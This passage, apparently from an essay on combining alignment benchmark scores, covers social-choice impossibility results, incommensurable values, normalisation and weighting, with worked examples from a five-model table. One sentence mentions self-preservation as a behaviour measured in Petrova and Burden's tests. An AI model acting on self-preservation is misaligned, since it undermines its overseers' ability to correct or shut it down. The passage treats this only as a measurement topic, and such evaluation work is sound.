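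If differences in score are comparable across measures, models should be ranked by the sum of their scores. On foundation alignment and reasoning, Claude scores 91.2 and 90.8, and GPT-4o scores 89.7 and 92.3, so both total 182.0. If only differences matter, an evaluator can subtract a constant from every score on a measure without changing the ranking. Subtracting 89.7 from the foundation scores and 90.8 from the reasoning scores leaves Claude with 1.5 and 0, and GPT-4o with 0 and 1.5. Each model leads by 1.5 on one measure, so they must tie if the measures count equally. The same steps show that any two models with equal totals tie, and a model with a higher total must rank above them. If one measure counts for more, the evaluator trades points between the measures at an unequal rate, which gives a weighted sum.

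With ratio scales, the evaluator can't move the zero point but can multiply each measure by a different number. Dividing the foundation scores by 89.7 and the reasoning scores by 90.8 gives Claude 1.0167 and 1, and GPT-4o 1 and 1.0165. Two models would be mirror images after this kind of rescaling if their scores had the same product, so the evaluator compares products instead of sums. Claude wins narrowly, by 8,280.96 to 8,279.31. The product needs no common unit because it balances a percentage change in one score against a percentage change in the other. In Welsch's example, the geometric mean (the square root of the product of the two figures) falls whichever unit the evaluator uses for phosphorus.

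But the product needs a meaningful zero, and alignment scores have more than one possible zero. An evaluator could instead measure how far each model falls short of the target. Claude's shortfalls are 8.8 and 9.2, with a product of 80.96, and GPT-4o's are 10.3 and 7.7, with a product of 79.31. A smaller shortfall is better, so GPT-4o now ranks above Claude. The product also fails if scores can be zero or negative, as the preferences in *DailyDilemmas* can. Hedden and Nebel explain in their proof that one measure then again determines the whole ranking.

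### Khmelnitskaya's theorem

The table assumes that all the measures have the same scale type, but an evaluator might well have a judge's ordinal ratings, an interval-scale questionnaire and a ratio-scale measure. Anna Khmelnitskaya studied such mixtures. *Social choice with independent subgroup utility scales* (Weymark and Khmelnitskaya, 2000) covered groups with ordinal and interval scales, and *Social Welfare Orderings for Different Subgroup Utility Scales* extended the result to other scales, including ratio scales.

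In Hedden and Nebel's version, there are at least three models, and the measures fall into at least two groups. Within a group, all measures have the same scale type and may or may not be comparable. Between groups, no comparison is possible. Arrow's conditions of universal domain, social ordering, Pareto and independence carry over from rankings to scores. Independence is milder here, because the rule may use the two models' scores and not only their order on each measure. No rule can meet these conditions together with four more:

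- Pareto indifference: two models with identical scores on every measure rank equally.
- Continuity: if one model ranks above another, sufficiently small changes in their scores don't alter that.
- Informational invariance: a permitted rescaling of one group leaves the ranking unchanged, whatever permitted rescaling the evaluator applies to the other groups.
- No dictatorial group: no single group fixes the whole ranking while the rule ignores all other measures, even as tiebreakers.

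The proof relies on the fact that every scale type allows multiplication by a positive number. Suppose there are two measures and a reference model scores 0 on both. Another model scores +1 and −1. Multiplying the first measure by 0.001 and the second by 1,000 turns these scores into +0.001 and −1,000, while the reference model stays at zero. By invariance, its order relative to the reference model stays the same. So either all models with a positive first score and a negative second score beat the reference model, or all lose to it. (They can't all tie with it, because some of them beat others on both measures.)

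The reference model scores 0 on both measures. Suppose every model with a positive first score beats it, even one that scores +0.000001 on the first measure and −1,000 on the second. By continuity, a model that scores 0 and −1,000 must be at least as good as the reference model. It can't be better, since it isn't higher on either measure, so the two tie and the second measure has no influence. The full proof extends this from zero to every other score, and from single measures to groups of measures.

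If scores on the two numerical measures in the five-model table could not be compared with scores on the two written measures, then by the theorem the ranking would have to follow one pair's order and ignore the other's.

Economists usually respond to Arrow's theorem by allowing comparisons of well-being between people. Hedden and Nebel think comparisons between different values are much less plausible. Two people's well-being is at least the same kind of thing, but it seems nonsensical to ask whether someone is more courageous than honest. Comparison is even harder when the size of the gap between two scores is meaningful on one measure but the other measure gives only an order.

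An evaluator could try to convert all the measures to the same scale type. Reducing everything to rankings discards information and makes Arrow's impossibility theorem apply again. Turning rankings into numbers, as win rate does, makes the result depend on which models are included in the comparison.

Restricting the possible tables doesn't help much either. Hedden and Nebel point out that a version of the theorem holds even when all the scores are known and fixed, if the models are diverse enough. Five models aren't diverse enough, so this theorem, like Arrow's, is a problem for a general method but not for a single small table.

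### Lexical priority, gaps and cycles

Hedden and Nebel consider several conditions that an evaluator might give up. Without continuity, one measure can have *lexical priority*, and the others serve only as tiebreakers. Some people would accept this for safety, on the grounds that no amount of eloquence makes up for helping with a bioweapon. But a lead of 0.1 points on the first measure would then outweigh a deficit of 50 on every other. The tiebreakers would also rarely matter. No two models in the five-model table tie on any measure, so giving foundation alignment priority means ranking by that measure alone.

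More elaborate rules avoid giving one group permanent priority. A rule could compare the lowest score in the first group, then the total of the second group, then the second-lowest score in the first group, and so on. The slightest drop in one score can still outweigh any gain elsewhere. Hedden and Nebel think this may suit some concepts but is too extreme for most.

If the ranking doesn't have to be complete, one option is to rank a model above another only when it dominates the other. In the five-model table, this rule would leave only two pairs unranked, Claude with GPT-4o and DeepSeek with Gemini. Such partial rankings can be useful in practice. Hedden and Nebel are sympathetic to the orthodox view that comparisons such as "more democratic" are complete, though they don't defend it in the paper. Because of the same view, they reject giving up transitivity, which would allow majority rule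 and its cycles.

The weight of each measure might also depend on something other than the scores, such as what the model is used for. Michael Morreau suggests that simplicity could matter more for theories in physics than in ecology. Similarly, consistency could matter more in a legal assistant than in a brainstorming tool. Hedden and Nebel reply that such cases usually show that nobody has yet found the basic dimensions. If consistency matters more in legal work, there should be a reason, such as the harm contradictory advice can do, and the evaluator could measure that instead.

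### Real changes and changes of unit

Hedden and Nebel's preferred solution is to give up informational invariance. They argue that this condition demands far more than the obvious requirement that a ranking not depend on whether someone uses kilograms or pounds. That requirement makes the condition look like the last one anyone should reject.

*Measurement Scales and Welfarist Social Choice* (Morreau and Weymark, 2016) points out that the standard theory of social choice can't distinguish a real change from a change of unit, because it records only numbers. Suppose two observers write down the length, width and height of some objects, and one observer's numbers are all twice the other's. That observer may think everything is twice as big, or may be measuring in half inches while the other uses inches. Invariance requires the same ranking in both cases, although only a change of unit justifies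 this.

An evaluator might rank models by a rule that treats one point on the 0–5 rating scale as equal to 10 percentage points on a dilemma test. If model A is one rating point closer to the target than model B but 8 percentage points behind on the dilemmas, A ranks higher under this rule.

| | A's lead on ratings | Value in percentage points | A's deficit on dilemmas | Higher model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
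| Original | 1 point out of 5 | 10 | 8 | A |
| Change of unit | 20 points out of 100 | 10 | 8 | A |
| Real change | 0.5 points out of 5 | 5 | 8 | B |

A stays ahead of B when the evaluator stretches the rating scale to 0–100, because the exchange rate changes with the scale. But if A's lead actually halves, B correctly overtakes it. Under the standard theory, both changes would count as permitted rescalings, so B could not overtake A in either case.

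The theorem's independence and invariance conditions also depend on incompatible assumptions about what the numbers mean. Independence is plausible only if the same number always stands for the same amount, because otherwise two tables with identical numbers could describe different models. But invariance is plausible only if the unit can change, so that the same number can stand for different amounts.

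The remedy is to rank models by the amounts themselves. Nebel argues in *Utils and Shmutils* that a rule should work with quantities such as "1 util" (a unit of well-being) instead of the bare number 1. In *Ethics without numbers*, Nebel replaces the numbers with the properties they represent. Hedden and Nebel extend this to measures of different types. An ordinal measure orders its degrees, an interval measure also orders the differences between them, and a ratio measure has an operation for adding degrees, much as lengths can be added by laying two rods end to end. The scale type is then a fact about the degrees, so the theory doesn't need a rule about rescaling numbers.

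Khmelnitskaya's theorem still holds in this setting, but its invariance condition now requires the ranking to stay the same under any real change that preserves the structure of each measure. For an interval scale, such changes include halving every difference. Hedden and Nebel see no general reason to accept this condition.

One argument for the condition is that perhaps no one can tell such changes apart, so without it the correct ranking would be unknowable. Another is that the changes may not be distinct possibilities at all. Rules that satisfy the condition may also be simpler. But these arguments are much more contentious than the idea that measuring in pounds or kilograms should lead to the same answer.

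Without the condition, many rules become possible. For example, the evaluator can assign numbers to the degrees of the ordinal measure, pick one difference on the interval measure and one amount on the ratio measure as units, and add up the resulting numbers. Hedden and Nebel use this rule only to show that the other conditions can all be met at once, and do not recommend it. They doubt that one method will suit every concept.

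Their argument rebuts the proof that a composite score is impossible, but it doesn't establish how to convert one score into another. An evaluator who adds ratings to dilemma scores must still defend a conversion of 10 percentage points instead of 5 or 20. Ordinal measures are the most difficult because the evaluator must also decide how much better a judge's 5 is than a 4, and the worry about unknowable rankings has some force there.

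### Values without a common unit

Some philosophers think there is no correct exchange rate. Isaiah Berlin held that values such as liberty, equality and mercy are incommensurable, and that some conflicts between them can't be resolved without real loss. Joseph Raz applied the word to options. He called two careers, such as law and playing the clarinet, incommensurable if neither is better and they aren't equally good. We can keep the two ideas separate by calling values incommensurable and such pairs of options *unranked*.

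Some options can be ranked even when the values involved are incommensurable. In *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, Wang (2025) gives the example of choosing between preventing the Holocaust and having a piece of cake. Each option is better in one respect, but the choice is easy. Likewise, Claude and GPT-4o may be rankable even though each leads on two measures. One could be better overall, or they could be equal.

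The *small-improvement argument* tries to rule out equality. Applied to Claude and GPT-4o, it has four steps:

1. An evaluator who knows all the scores judges that neither model is more aligned. Claude is more consistent, and GPT-4o gives better reasons.
2. Imagine an improved Claude that scores 0.1 points higher on every measure. It is more aligned than the actual Claude.
3. If Claude and GPT-4o were equally aligned, the improved Claude would have to be more aligned than GPT-4o.
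4. The evaluator still judges that neither is more aligned. Claude and GPT-4o are therefore not equal, and they are unranked.

A range of weights can represent this judgement, but a single composite score can't, because one number is always higher than, lower than or equal to another. Suppose the evaluator thinks consistency could deserve anywhere from 5% to 25% of the total weight, with the rest split equally. At 25%, Claude leads by 0.85 points. At 5%, GPT-4o leads by 0.23, and would still lead by 0.13 if Claude scored 0.1 higher on everything. Alan Hájek and Wlodek Rabinowicz, whose model Wang uses, explain unranked options this way, as cases where more than one order is permissible.

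Ruth Chang agrees that one option can be neither better than, worse than nor equal to another, but thinks the two may still be comparable. GPT-4o is clearly more aligned than LLaMA, which trails it on every measure. We could improve LLaMA by tiny amounts until its scores match Claude's, and it is hard to believe that any one of these improvements would stop it being comparable with GPT-4o. If that never happens, Claude and GPT-4o are comparable, and since none of the three usual relations holds between them, Chang would say they are *on a par*. The weak point is the series of tiny steps, because similar reasoning leads to the false conclusion that removing sand one grain at a time never turns a heap into something else.

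### Vagueness, trade-offs and grammar

Many philosophers accept the evaluator's hesitation but attribute it to vagueness. In *Multidimensional Adjectives*, D'Ambrosio and Hedden compare Bill, who has strong muscles and bones but a mediocre heart, with a series of possible versions of Suzy. Each version has slightly weaker muscles and bones than Bill, and a slightly better heart than the version before. The first is clearly less healthy than Bill and the last is clearly healthier, but nobody can point to the version where this changes.

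On this view, it is definitely true that one of two people is at least as healthy as the other, but it can be indefinite which one, because the meaning of "healthier" allows several ways of combining the dimensions. The same could be true of "more aligned". The small-improvement argument would then fail at step 4, because the evaluator's reluctance to rank the improved Claude higher would show only that the case is borderline.

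The difference matters less for a published ranking than it may seem. If Claude and GPT-4o are unranked, it is false to list Claude as more aligned. If it is vague which model is more aligned, listing Claude first presents a borderline verdict as definite. Better measurement or more thought would be the obvious remedy only if, as a third view holds, there is a correct order that evaluators don't know. Wang calls this view a minority position.

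A second reply is that people trade values off all the time. Wang describes a possible system for allocating donated livers that ranks patients by medical urgency minus a fixed penalty for their distance from the donor hospital. The designers of self-driving cars add up weighted terms for safety, comfort and energy use. These examples show that people can set exchange rates between values and accept the results, which counts against the idea that such choices are impossible or always irrational. The rates may still be wrong, and Wang notes that nobody defends the weights in the cars as an ethical judgement.

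A third reply appeals to grammar. If someone denies that Claude is at least as aligned as GPT-4o, it sounds as if GPT-4o must be more aligned. Some philosophers, including Nebel, argue that every genuine comparative requires a complete order of the things it applies to. "Logically stronger than" seems to be a counterexample, since two theories may each imply things that the other doesn't. D'Ambrosio and Hedden doubt that this phrase is the comparative of "logically strong". Even if the grammatical argument succeeds, it doesn't establish which complete order is right, so it doesn't support equal weights in particular.

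Thinking more carefully about the values can sometimes remove the conflict. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) models an agent who refines broad values into more specific ones. Under a mild condition, there is a nonzero chance that one option will then turn out better on every value, so the agent can choose without weighting the values. An evaluator who worked out what good moral reasoning requires might find that Claude's 1.5-point deficit disappears. But the chance of this may be small, and further thought could also confirm the conflict.

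### Incommensurability in writing on AI alignment

Recent papers on alignment use these ideas mainly to criticise the training of models on human preferences. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) objects that people who compare two answers generally have to choose one and can't report that the answers are incomparable. It concludes that the current procedure is "flawed from the start".

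Forced choices lose some information, but the conclusion is too strong, because they can still be informative when people have a preference. Adding an "incomparable" button might not recover the missing information. As Wang points out, people would have to distinguish incomparability from indifference and uncertainty, which takes careful conceptual work.

*Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) goes further and calls on the field to confront the weaknesses of utility maximisation and rational choice theory. It criticises the idea that each person computes a single utility function in the brain. That may be a fair criticism of some psychological models, but standard decision theory doesn't depend on the idea. In the account Wang summarises, a utility function is any assignment of numbers that matches a person's order of preference, whatever happens in the person's brain. The incommensurability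 argument is an objection to a different assumption, that the order is complete.

*Measuring the Machine* (Johnson, 2026) applies pluralism to evaluation. It criticises a chart by Anthropic that merges helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness into one accuracy score, and recommends reporting distributions of answers instead of single verdicts. This is good advice where populations disagree, but incommensurability is a separate problem, because people who agreed about every value could still be unable to rank two models.

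Wang claims that AI agents which optimise a weighted sum can't recognise a hard choice, because the sum always produces a winner or a tie. Listing the undominated options doesn't distinguish hard choices from easy ones or from ties. Wang suggests giving an agent several reward functions with slightly different weights and having it treat a choice as hard when the functions rank different options first. Wang discusses this only as a concept and doesn't test it. Someone also still has to decide how far the weights can vary, such as whether consistency may count for as little as 5%.

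The boldest use of the argument is in *The Specification Trap* (Spizzirri, 2026). Spizzirri argues that if Berlin is right, no consistent utility function can represent human values completely, and there are "no correct weights" because the values have no common measure. Elsewhere in the paper, Spizzirri drops the condition and writes that Berlin's critique shows the assumption of a utility function to be false.

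This claim is stronger than the philosophy supports, for three reasons. First, a complete order doesn't require a common unit. Lexical priority produces one without any unit, and Hedden and Nebel's rules produce one from measures they regard as incomparable. Second, values can be incomplete without being inconsistent, and a set of utility functions can represent them, as the range of weights did for Claude and GPT-4o. Third, some weights are better than others even if no single set is correct. LLaMA stays at the bottom of the five-model table under any positive weights, and an evaluator who gave honesty no weight would be making a mistake.

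Spizzirri's argument is stronger for systems that have to act. A content moderator that keeps a list of undominated options must eventually pick one, either by weighting the values, choosing arbitrarily or asking a person. Someone ranking language models can instead publish two models' scores without placing one above the other.

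## Putting scores on a common scale and weighting them

An evaluator who wants one number per model has to decide how large a gain on one measure makes up for a loss on another. Evaluators usually do this by first normalising the scores, or rescaling each measure to a common range or spread, and then giving each measure a weight. Both steps multiply a measure's scores by some number, so normalisation is a kind of weighting, even if the stated weights are equal.

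### Four ways to rescale a score

The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), written mainly for indices that compare countries, lists nine normalisation methods. Two of these rescale a measure by the spread of its scores, and another compares each score with a fixed reference, which for language models could be a human score. The table shows these three methods alongside a plain average of raw scores.

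| Method | Formula for each measure | What counts as an equal gain |
|---|---|---|
| Raw average | score | One point on any measure |
| Min-max scaling | (score − lowest score) / (highest score − lowest score) | The whole distance from the worst model to the best |
| Z-score | (score − mean score) / standard deviation | One standard deviation among the models tested |
| Human reference | score / human score | The same percentage of the human score |

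In the five-model table, foundation alignment scores span 12.9 points and consistency scores span 19.7. A raw average counts a point on either score equally. Min-max scaling rescales each range to 1, so a foundation point counts as much as 19.7 / 12.9 = 1.53 consistency points. With z-scores, it counts as much as 1.46, the ratio of the two standard deviations.

Neither rate comes from a view about ethics. If all five models scored between 89 and 90 on consistency, min-max scaling would make that one-point difference count as much as 12.9 points of foundation alignment, and z-scores would also magnify it. Both methods hide whether the models differ by a little or a lot, though they can suit measures whose units are arbitrary. *ScoringBench* (2026), which compares AI models that make predictions from tables of data, averages z-scores so that a dataset's difficulty and scale don't affect the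 result.

### Why a wide spread dominates a raw average

Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli (2011), in *Ratings and rankings*, imagine a university dean who averages scores for publications, teaching and administrative work because he wants them to count equally. The scores are uncorrelated, but publications have seven times the variance of each of the other two. The squared correlation with the average is then 0.78 for publications and 0.11 for each of the others. (The paper prints 0.016 for the others, but its formula gives 1/9.) Teaching has little effect on who comes first because staff differ much less in teaching than in publications.

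The effect is milder in the five-model table. Each measure has a stated weight of 25%, but consistency accounts for 30% of the variance in the plain mean and foundation alignment for only 21%. (These shares come from each measure's covariance with the mean.)

Whether this is a fault depends on what the evaluator means by equal weights. If a point of consistency is worth as much as a point of foundation alignment, consistency should influence the ranking more, because the models differ more on it. An evaluator who wants each measure to have the same influence has to rescale the scores so that their spreads are equal, and a point on one original scale will then no longer count as much as a point on the other.

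Even after standardisation, correlated measures have more influence on the average. Suppose the dean's teaching and administration scores have a correlation of 0.7. The squared correlation with the average is now 0.23 for publications and 0.66 for each of the other two. Paruolo and colleagues examined six real indices, including two university rankings, and found that in most cases no set of non-negative weights would give the measures their stated importance. *Purely analytic composites* (2026) offers an algebraic method that makes the contributions of standardised measures match any chosen weights.

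Language model leaderboards have the same problem. *BenchScope* (Sha and Zhao, 2026) studied the Open LLM Leaderboard, which scored 4,576 models by averaging their results on six benchmarks. Two of the six, BBH and MMLU-Pro, had a correlation of 0.96, so the average counted nearly the same thing twice. The model with the highest average ranked 441st in mathematics.

A high correlation doesn't prove double counting. The OECD gives the example of two measures of how ready firms are for online business: the share that use the internet and the share that have a website. Their correlation was 0.88, but they may describe different things. In the five-model table, foundation alignment and consistency have a correlation of 0.99, and reasoning and dilemmas have one of 0.98. If each pair measures one thing, the plain mean counts both things twice, so they keep equal weight relative to each other.

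### Dropping LLaMA reverses third place

DeepSeek beats Gemini by 4.4 points on reasoning and 0.7 on dilemmas, and trails by 1.7 on foundation alignment and 3.2 on consistency. With equal weights, the order of the two depends on the normalisation method and on whether last-placed LLaMA stays in the table:

| Method | Value of a foundation point, in reasoning points | DeepSeek-V3 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Higher model |
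|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw average | 1.00 | 86.125 | 86.075 | DeepSeek |
| Min-max, five models | 1.29 | 0.656 | 0.652 | DeepSeek |
| Min-max, without LLaMA | 1.62 | 0.174 | 0.181 | Gemini |
| Z-scores, five models | 1.33 | 0.061 | 0.058 | DeepSeek |
| Z-scores, without LLaMA | 1.63 | −0.878 | −0.837 | Gemini |

LLaMA sets the bottom of every range. Without it, the range of foundation alignment shrinks from 12.9 points to 4.7, and the range of reasoning from 16.7 to 7.6. The foundation alignment range shrinks by the larger factor, so each of its points counts for more relative to a reasoning point. Under min-max scaling, Gemini's 1.7-point lead on foundation alignment equals 2.2 reasoning points with LLaMA in the table and 2.7 without it, which is enough to put Gemini ahead. The z-score ranking reverses for the same reason, because LLaMA's low scores had inflated the standard deviations.

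With min-max scaling, a change in LLaMA's score can reorder the other models even if LLaMA stays in the comparison. If LLaMA had scored 80 on foundation alignment instead of 78.3, it would still be last on everything, but Gemini would rank slightly ahead of DeepSeek. An error in LLaMA's score also changes the other models' scaled scores. Jiao and colleagues give LLaMA a lower foundation score of 76.3 in their text, and using it would nearly double DeepSeek's lead over Gemini, from 0.005 to 0.009.

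Both methods therefore violate the independence of irrelevant alternatives, even though they use scores, not just rankings. They also make it hard to follow a model over time. When a new model gets the highest score yet on a measure, min-max scaling lowers the other models' scores, so a developer whose model has dropped from 0.8 to 0.7 can't tell from the score alone whether the model got worse.

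### Fixed reference points

An evaluator can avoid this by choosing reference points that don't depend on the models tested. If every score is a percentage of what people score on the same measure, adding or removing LLaMA doesn't change the scores of DeepSeek or Gemini. The raw average has the same advantage, since its reference points are always 0 and 100.

The reference points then need to be justified. Jiao and colleagues give a human baseline for each of the five moral foundations, from 95.2 for care down to 86.1 for purity, but none for reasoning, consistency or dilemmas. If people would score 90 on all four measures, dividing by 90 leaves DeepSeek ahead, as in the raw average. If they would score only 80 on consistency, each consistency point counts for more, and Gemini leads by 0.987 to 0.986. Finding out how people score on consistency would require choosing which people to test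 and giving them the related questions.

The zero point also affects the ranking. Even the worst possible answer can earn 50 for foundation alignment, so an evaluator could reasonably rescale the measure so that 50 becomes 0 and 100 stays at 100. This doubles the gaps between models on that measure and puts Gemini ahead, 83.1 to 82.8. Moving the zero point to 11 would be enough to put Gemini ahead.

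An evaluator who uses fixed reference points still has to choose an exchange rate, but can choose and defend the reference points before seeing any results. With min-max scaling or z-scores, the rate depends on which models are in the table.

### What a weight means

In a weighted average, the ratio of two weights determines how many points gained on one measure offset a point lost on the other. If reasoning has a weight of 30% and consistency 10%, a three-point gain in consistency offsets a one-point loss in reasoning.

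In a composite that lets strengths offset weaknesses, the weights set how much of one score makes up for a loss in another. People usually read them as statements of importance, which the OECD points out is a mistake. Asking whether consistency is more important than reasoning can't settle a weight, because the weight depends on the units of the scores and the answer doesn't. If an evaluator reported consistency out of 10 instead of 100, its weight relative to the others would have to be ten times as large to keep the same trade-off. It is better to ask how many points of consistency someone would give up for one point of reasoning, with examples of what a point looks like in a model's answers.

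*Equal weights* are the most common choice. They are simple and make it harder for an evaluator to favour a particular model, but they still determine how much a gain on one framework's score offsets a loss on another's. The OECD warns that equal weights can disguise the lack of any basis for the weighting.

*Expert or public weights* at least rest on someone's considered opinion. In a budget allocation exercise, experts divide a fixed number of points, often 100, among the measures. The OECD recommends this for at most 10 to 12 measures, because more would overload the experts. Opinion polls are an inexpensive way to ask the public. With either method, people may judge importance without considering how widely scores range on each measure, so their weights may not match the rates at which they would trade one measure against another.

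*Value Compass Benchmarks* (Yao, Yi and colleagues, 2025) scores 33 language models on 27 dimensions from four value systems. Its website averages the dimensions by default and lets users choose the dimensions and set their own weights. This is a good way to find a model for one person or company, but it doesn't produce a ranking that everyone shares.

*Weights from the data* are calculated without asking anyone how much each measure should count. Principal component analysis gives the most weight to measures that vary together, so a measure that doesn't vary with the rest gets little. Paruolo and colleagues note that such weights don't reflect how important each measure is meant to be and are hard to explain. An index of countries' market regulation used these weights at first and later switched to a simpler method.

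CRITIC, another statistical method, does nearly the opposite, giving a measure more weight the less it agrees with the others. It multiplies the measure's standard deviation after min-max scaling by the sum of (1 − correlation) over the other measures. In the five-model table, CRITIC gives reasoning 32% of the weight and foundation alignment 19%, and DeepSeek ranks above Gemini whether or not LLaMA is included. CRITIC would probably give self-preservation one of the largest weights of the 37, because it barely correlated with the other behaviours in Petrova and Burden's tests.

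*Benchmark Health Index* (2026), which ranks benchmarks by quality, added random noise to its scores and found the ranking somewhat more stable with CRITIC weights than with equal weights at most noise levels. A stable ranking can still imply trade-offs between values that nobody would defend, because data on how models differ can't establish how much each difference matters.

### Equal by framework or by dimension

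"Equal weights" is ambiguous unless the evaluator says whether the weights apply to dimensions or to frameworks. Suppose an evaluator combines Aristotle's eleven virtues with the two axes of the World Values Survey, after choosing a target for each dimension. If each dimension gets equal weight, the virtues get 11/13 of the total, or about 85%. If each framework gets equal weight, the virtues get 50%, and one survey axis counts as much as five and a half virtues.

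| Model (invented scores) | Each survey axis | Each virtue | Equal by framework | Equal by dimension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 60 | 70.0 | 63.1 |
| B | 60 | 65 | 62.5 | 64.2 |

Model A wins clearly if the frameworks count equally, and loses if the dimensions do.

Averaging over the 34 usable dimensions in *DailyDilemmas* would give 38% of the weight to Plutchik's wheel, because 13 of them are emotions, and only 6% to the World Values Survey. Yao and colleagues use 27 dimensions, including Schwartz's ten basic values and five moral foundations. Counting all 27 equally would give Schwartz twice the weight of Moral Foundations Theory merely because he divided values more finely.

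Weighting by framework stops a long list of values from dominating, but it lets people increase the weight of an approach by adding more frameworks. A supporter of virtue ethics, for example, could add a second list of virtues. Weighting by framework also treats a framework with two axes as covering as much of what matters as one with eleven virtues. Neither weighting by framework nor weighting by individual value is neutral, so the evaluator needs a reason for the choice, such as how much of human morality each framework describes.

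The five-model table has the same ambiguity. Jiao and colleagues say their benchmark has three dimensions (foundations, reasoning and consistency), but they average four columns. If dilemmas counted as part of reasoning, each dimension would get a third of the weight and Gemini would lead DeepSeek, 86.6 to 85.8.

### Tipping points in the five-model table

An evaluator who can't defend exact weights can still work out how much the weights would have to change to alter the ranking. The four measures form two pairs, and both measures in a pair rank the models identically, so the simplest approach is to vary the weight of each pair while keeping the weights within it equal.

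On average, Gemini leads DeepSeek by 2.45 points on foundation alignment and consistency, and trails by 2.55 on reasoning and dilemmas. If *w* is the total weight of foundation alignment and consistency, the two models tie when:

2.45 × w = 2.55 × (1 − w)

This gives *w* = 0.51. Claude leads GPT-4o by an average of 3.2 points on foundation alignment and consistency, and trails by 1.5 on the other pair. They tie when reasoning and dilemmas together have 3.2 / 4.7 = 68% of the weight. The full ranking is therefore:

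| Weight of foundation alignment and consistency | Order |
|---|---|
| Below 32% | GPT-4o, Claude, DeepSeek, Gemini, LLaMA |
| 32% to 51% | Claude, GPT-4o, DeepSeek, Gemini, LLaMA |
| Above 51% | Claude, GPT-4o, Gemini, DeepSeek, LLaMA |

Equal weights put 50% on each pair, and a shift of one percentage point between the pairs could reverse third and fourth place. There is no ethical reason to choose a weight of 50% over 52%, so the raw scores don't show that DeepSeek is more aligned than Gemini.

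Claude's lead over GPT-4o is less sensitive to the choice of weights. GPT-4o would overtake Claude only if an evaluator gave the written measures more than twice the weight of the numerical ones. Some evaluators might do this, since a model's reasons may reveal more than its ratings, but they would need to justify that choice.

Normalisation changes these thresholds. Under min-max scaling, Gemini passes DeepSeek at a weight of 52% with LLaMA in the table and 49% without it, so dropping LLaMA changes which of the two ranks higher under equal weights. GPT-4o passes Claude at 65% with LLaMA and 66% without it, so Claude stays first under equal weights in both cases.

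Tipping points are less informative if the evaluator varies the weights in only one way. If the weights within a pair can also differ, GPT-4o can pass Claude sooner, because most of Claude's advantage comes from consistency alone. Sha and Zhao drew random weights for the six benchmarks on the Open LLM Leaderboard, and a different model came first 38% of the time.

### How the Global Index on Responsible AI tests itself

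Some composites are published with checks of this kind. *Global Index on Responsible AI* (Adeleke, Adams and colleagues, 2026) ranks 135 countries by how responsibly they govern AI. It scores governments rather than models, but building it required the same choices. The index gives 60% of the weight to government policy, 30% to enabling conditions such as the rule of law and cybersecurity, and 10% to the work of civil society organisations.

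The index's core team set the weights in a budget allocation exercise, dividing 100 points. Civil society gets only 10%, partly because its influence on policy is indirect and partly because the data are patchier and harder to compare. If weights are exchange rates, the second reason doesn't justify a lower weight, because poor data make a score less certain but don't make civil society less valuable. Under these weights, a country can make up for losing six points on civil society by gaining one point on policy.

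The index also normalises scores in more than one way. It scales policy scores using the theoretical limits, 0 and 22, so one country's score doesn't depend on any other's. It scales data from outside sources, such as those on the rule of law, using the lowest and highest values among the countries.

A statistical audit then calculated 47 alternative rankings:

- Forty-two came from combining seven normalisation methods with three sets of weights (the index's own, equal and random) and two kinds of average (arithmetic and geometric).
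- Four used only each country's rank on the indicators. Two of these were Borda rankings, in which a country gets a point for every country it beats on an indicator, much like win rate.
- One compared countries in pairs on the three parts of the index.

Changing the normalisation method affected the ranking least, followed by changing the weights and then using rank-based methods. The pairwise comparison and the geometric averages affected it most.

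Norway stayed first throughout the published range of results, but ranks in the middle of the table varied much more. South Africa ranks 77th, with a range from 48th to 79th, and China ranks 42nd, with a range from 40th to 72nd. Even among the linear methods, which changed the results least, about a third of countries moved more than ten places.

The published ranges understate the uncertainty. For each country, they cover only 13 of the 47 rankings, those from linear normalisation and arithmetic averages with the most extreme results at either end removed. Adeleke and colleagues explain that these methods match the index's design and are the easiest to interpret. This choice is reasonable for readers who accept the design and want to know how much its details matter. But readers who doubt that strong policy should make up for a silenced civil society need the ranges that include geometric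 averages, which penalise unbalanced results.

The audit still does more than most rankings of language models, because it lets readers see that changing the weights, within the range tested, affects South Africa's place but not Norway's.

### SPQR and a stable top three

*SPQR* (Alam, Saadi and colleagues, 2025) ranks methods for stopping image generators such as Stable Diffusion from producing violent or sexual pictures. Each method gets four scores: safety, adherence to the user's prompt, image quality, and robustness, meaning how well the safety lasts when someone later trains the model on harmless images. The composite is the harmonic mean of the four, which drops sharply if any one score is low.

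The researchers recalculated the ranking of eleven methods in nine ways, and the same three methods stayed on top every time. Three of the recalculations changed the normalisation, including one that scored image quality against fixed limits instead of the best and worst methods tested. Three changed how steeply the robustness score falls as safety declines. The last three gave safety or robustness two or three times the weight of the other scores.

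Alam and colleagues write that only ranks 10 and 11 changed order, but their figures imply a few more changes. Swapping two adjacent methods out of eleven gives a rank correlation of 0.991 with the original ranking, while the three robustness variants have correlations between 0.964 and 0.973. These changes must have been below the top three.

All nine variants kept the harmonic mean. With a plain average of the published scores for general training images, the top three are still RECE (0.956), UCE (0.941) and ESD (0.883). The first two places are secure because RECE beats UCE on three of the four measures and trails by only 0.004 on prompt adherence, while UCE is far more robust than ESD. Third place is much closer, since the harmonic mean puts ESD only 0.001 ahead of SPM in fourth.

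The choice of training images changed the ranking more than any of the nine formulas did. When the later training used captions in other languages, a method called MACE came second and ESD dropped out of the top three. With artistic and medical images, STEREO came third. An evaluator who varied only the weights and the normalisation would have missed these changes.

*Epistemic Stance Flexibility Probing* (2026) reported a similar result for its July 2026 leaderboard of language models. It measures how far models change the way they express themselves when a prompt calls for it, using a composite score with four constants set by judgement. Under other scoring rules that combined the same contrast measures, the top four models stayed the same, and at most about one pair of models in ten changed order. Changing the upper limit used for normalisation made no difference. Removing one of the formula's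 multipliers reordered some models, but DeepSeek-V3.2 remained first.

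## Choosing the aggregation rule

After choosing the scales and weights, an evaluator still has to decide how to treat models that score high on some values and low on others. Suppose one model scores 70 on both honesty and care, while another scores 100 on honesty and much less on care. Aggregation rules differ mainly in how much they let the second model's high honesty score make up for its low care score.

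### Four ways of combining scores

The arithmetic mean of *n* scores is their sum divided by *n*. The geometric mean is the *n*th root of their product. The harmonic mean is *n* divided by the sum of 1/score. The worst-score rule ranks each model by its lowest score.

| Rule | Care score at which the uneven model ties | Value of one point on a score of 40, in points on a score of 80 | What the rule assumes |
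|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 40 | 1 | A point is worth the same on every measure and at every level |
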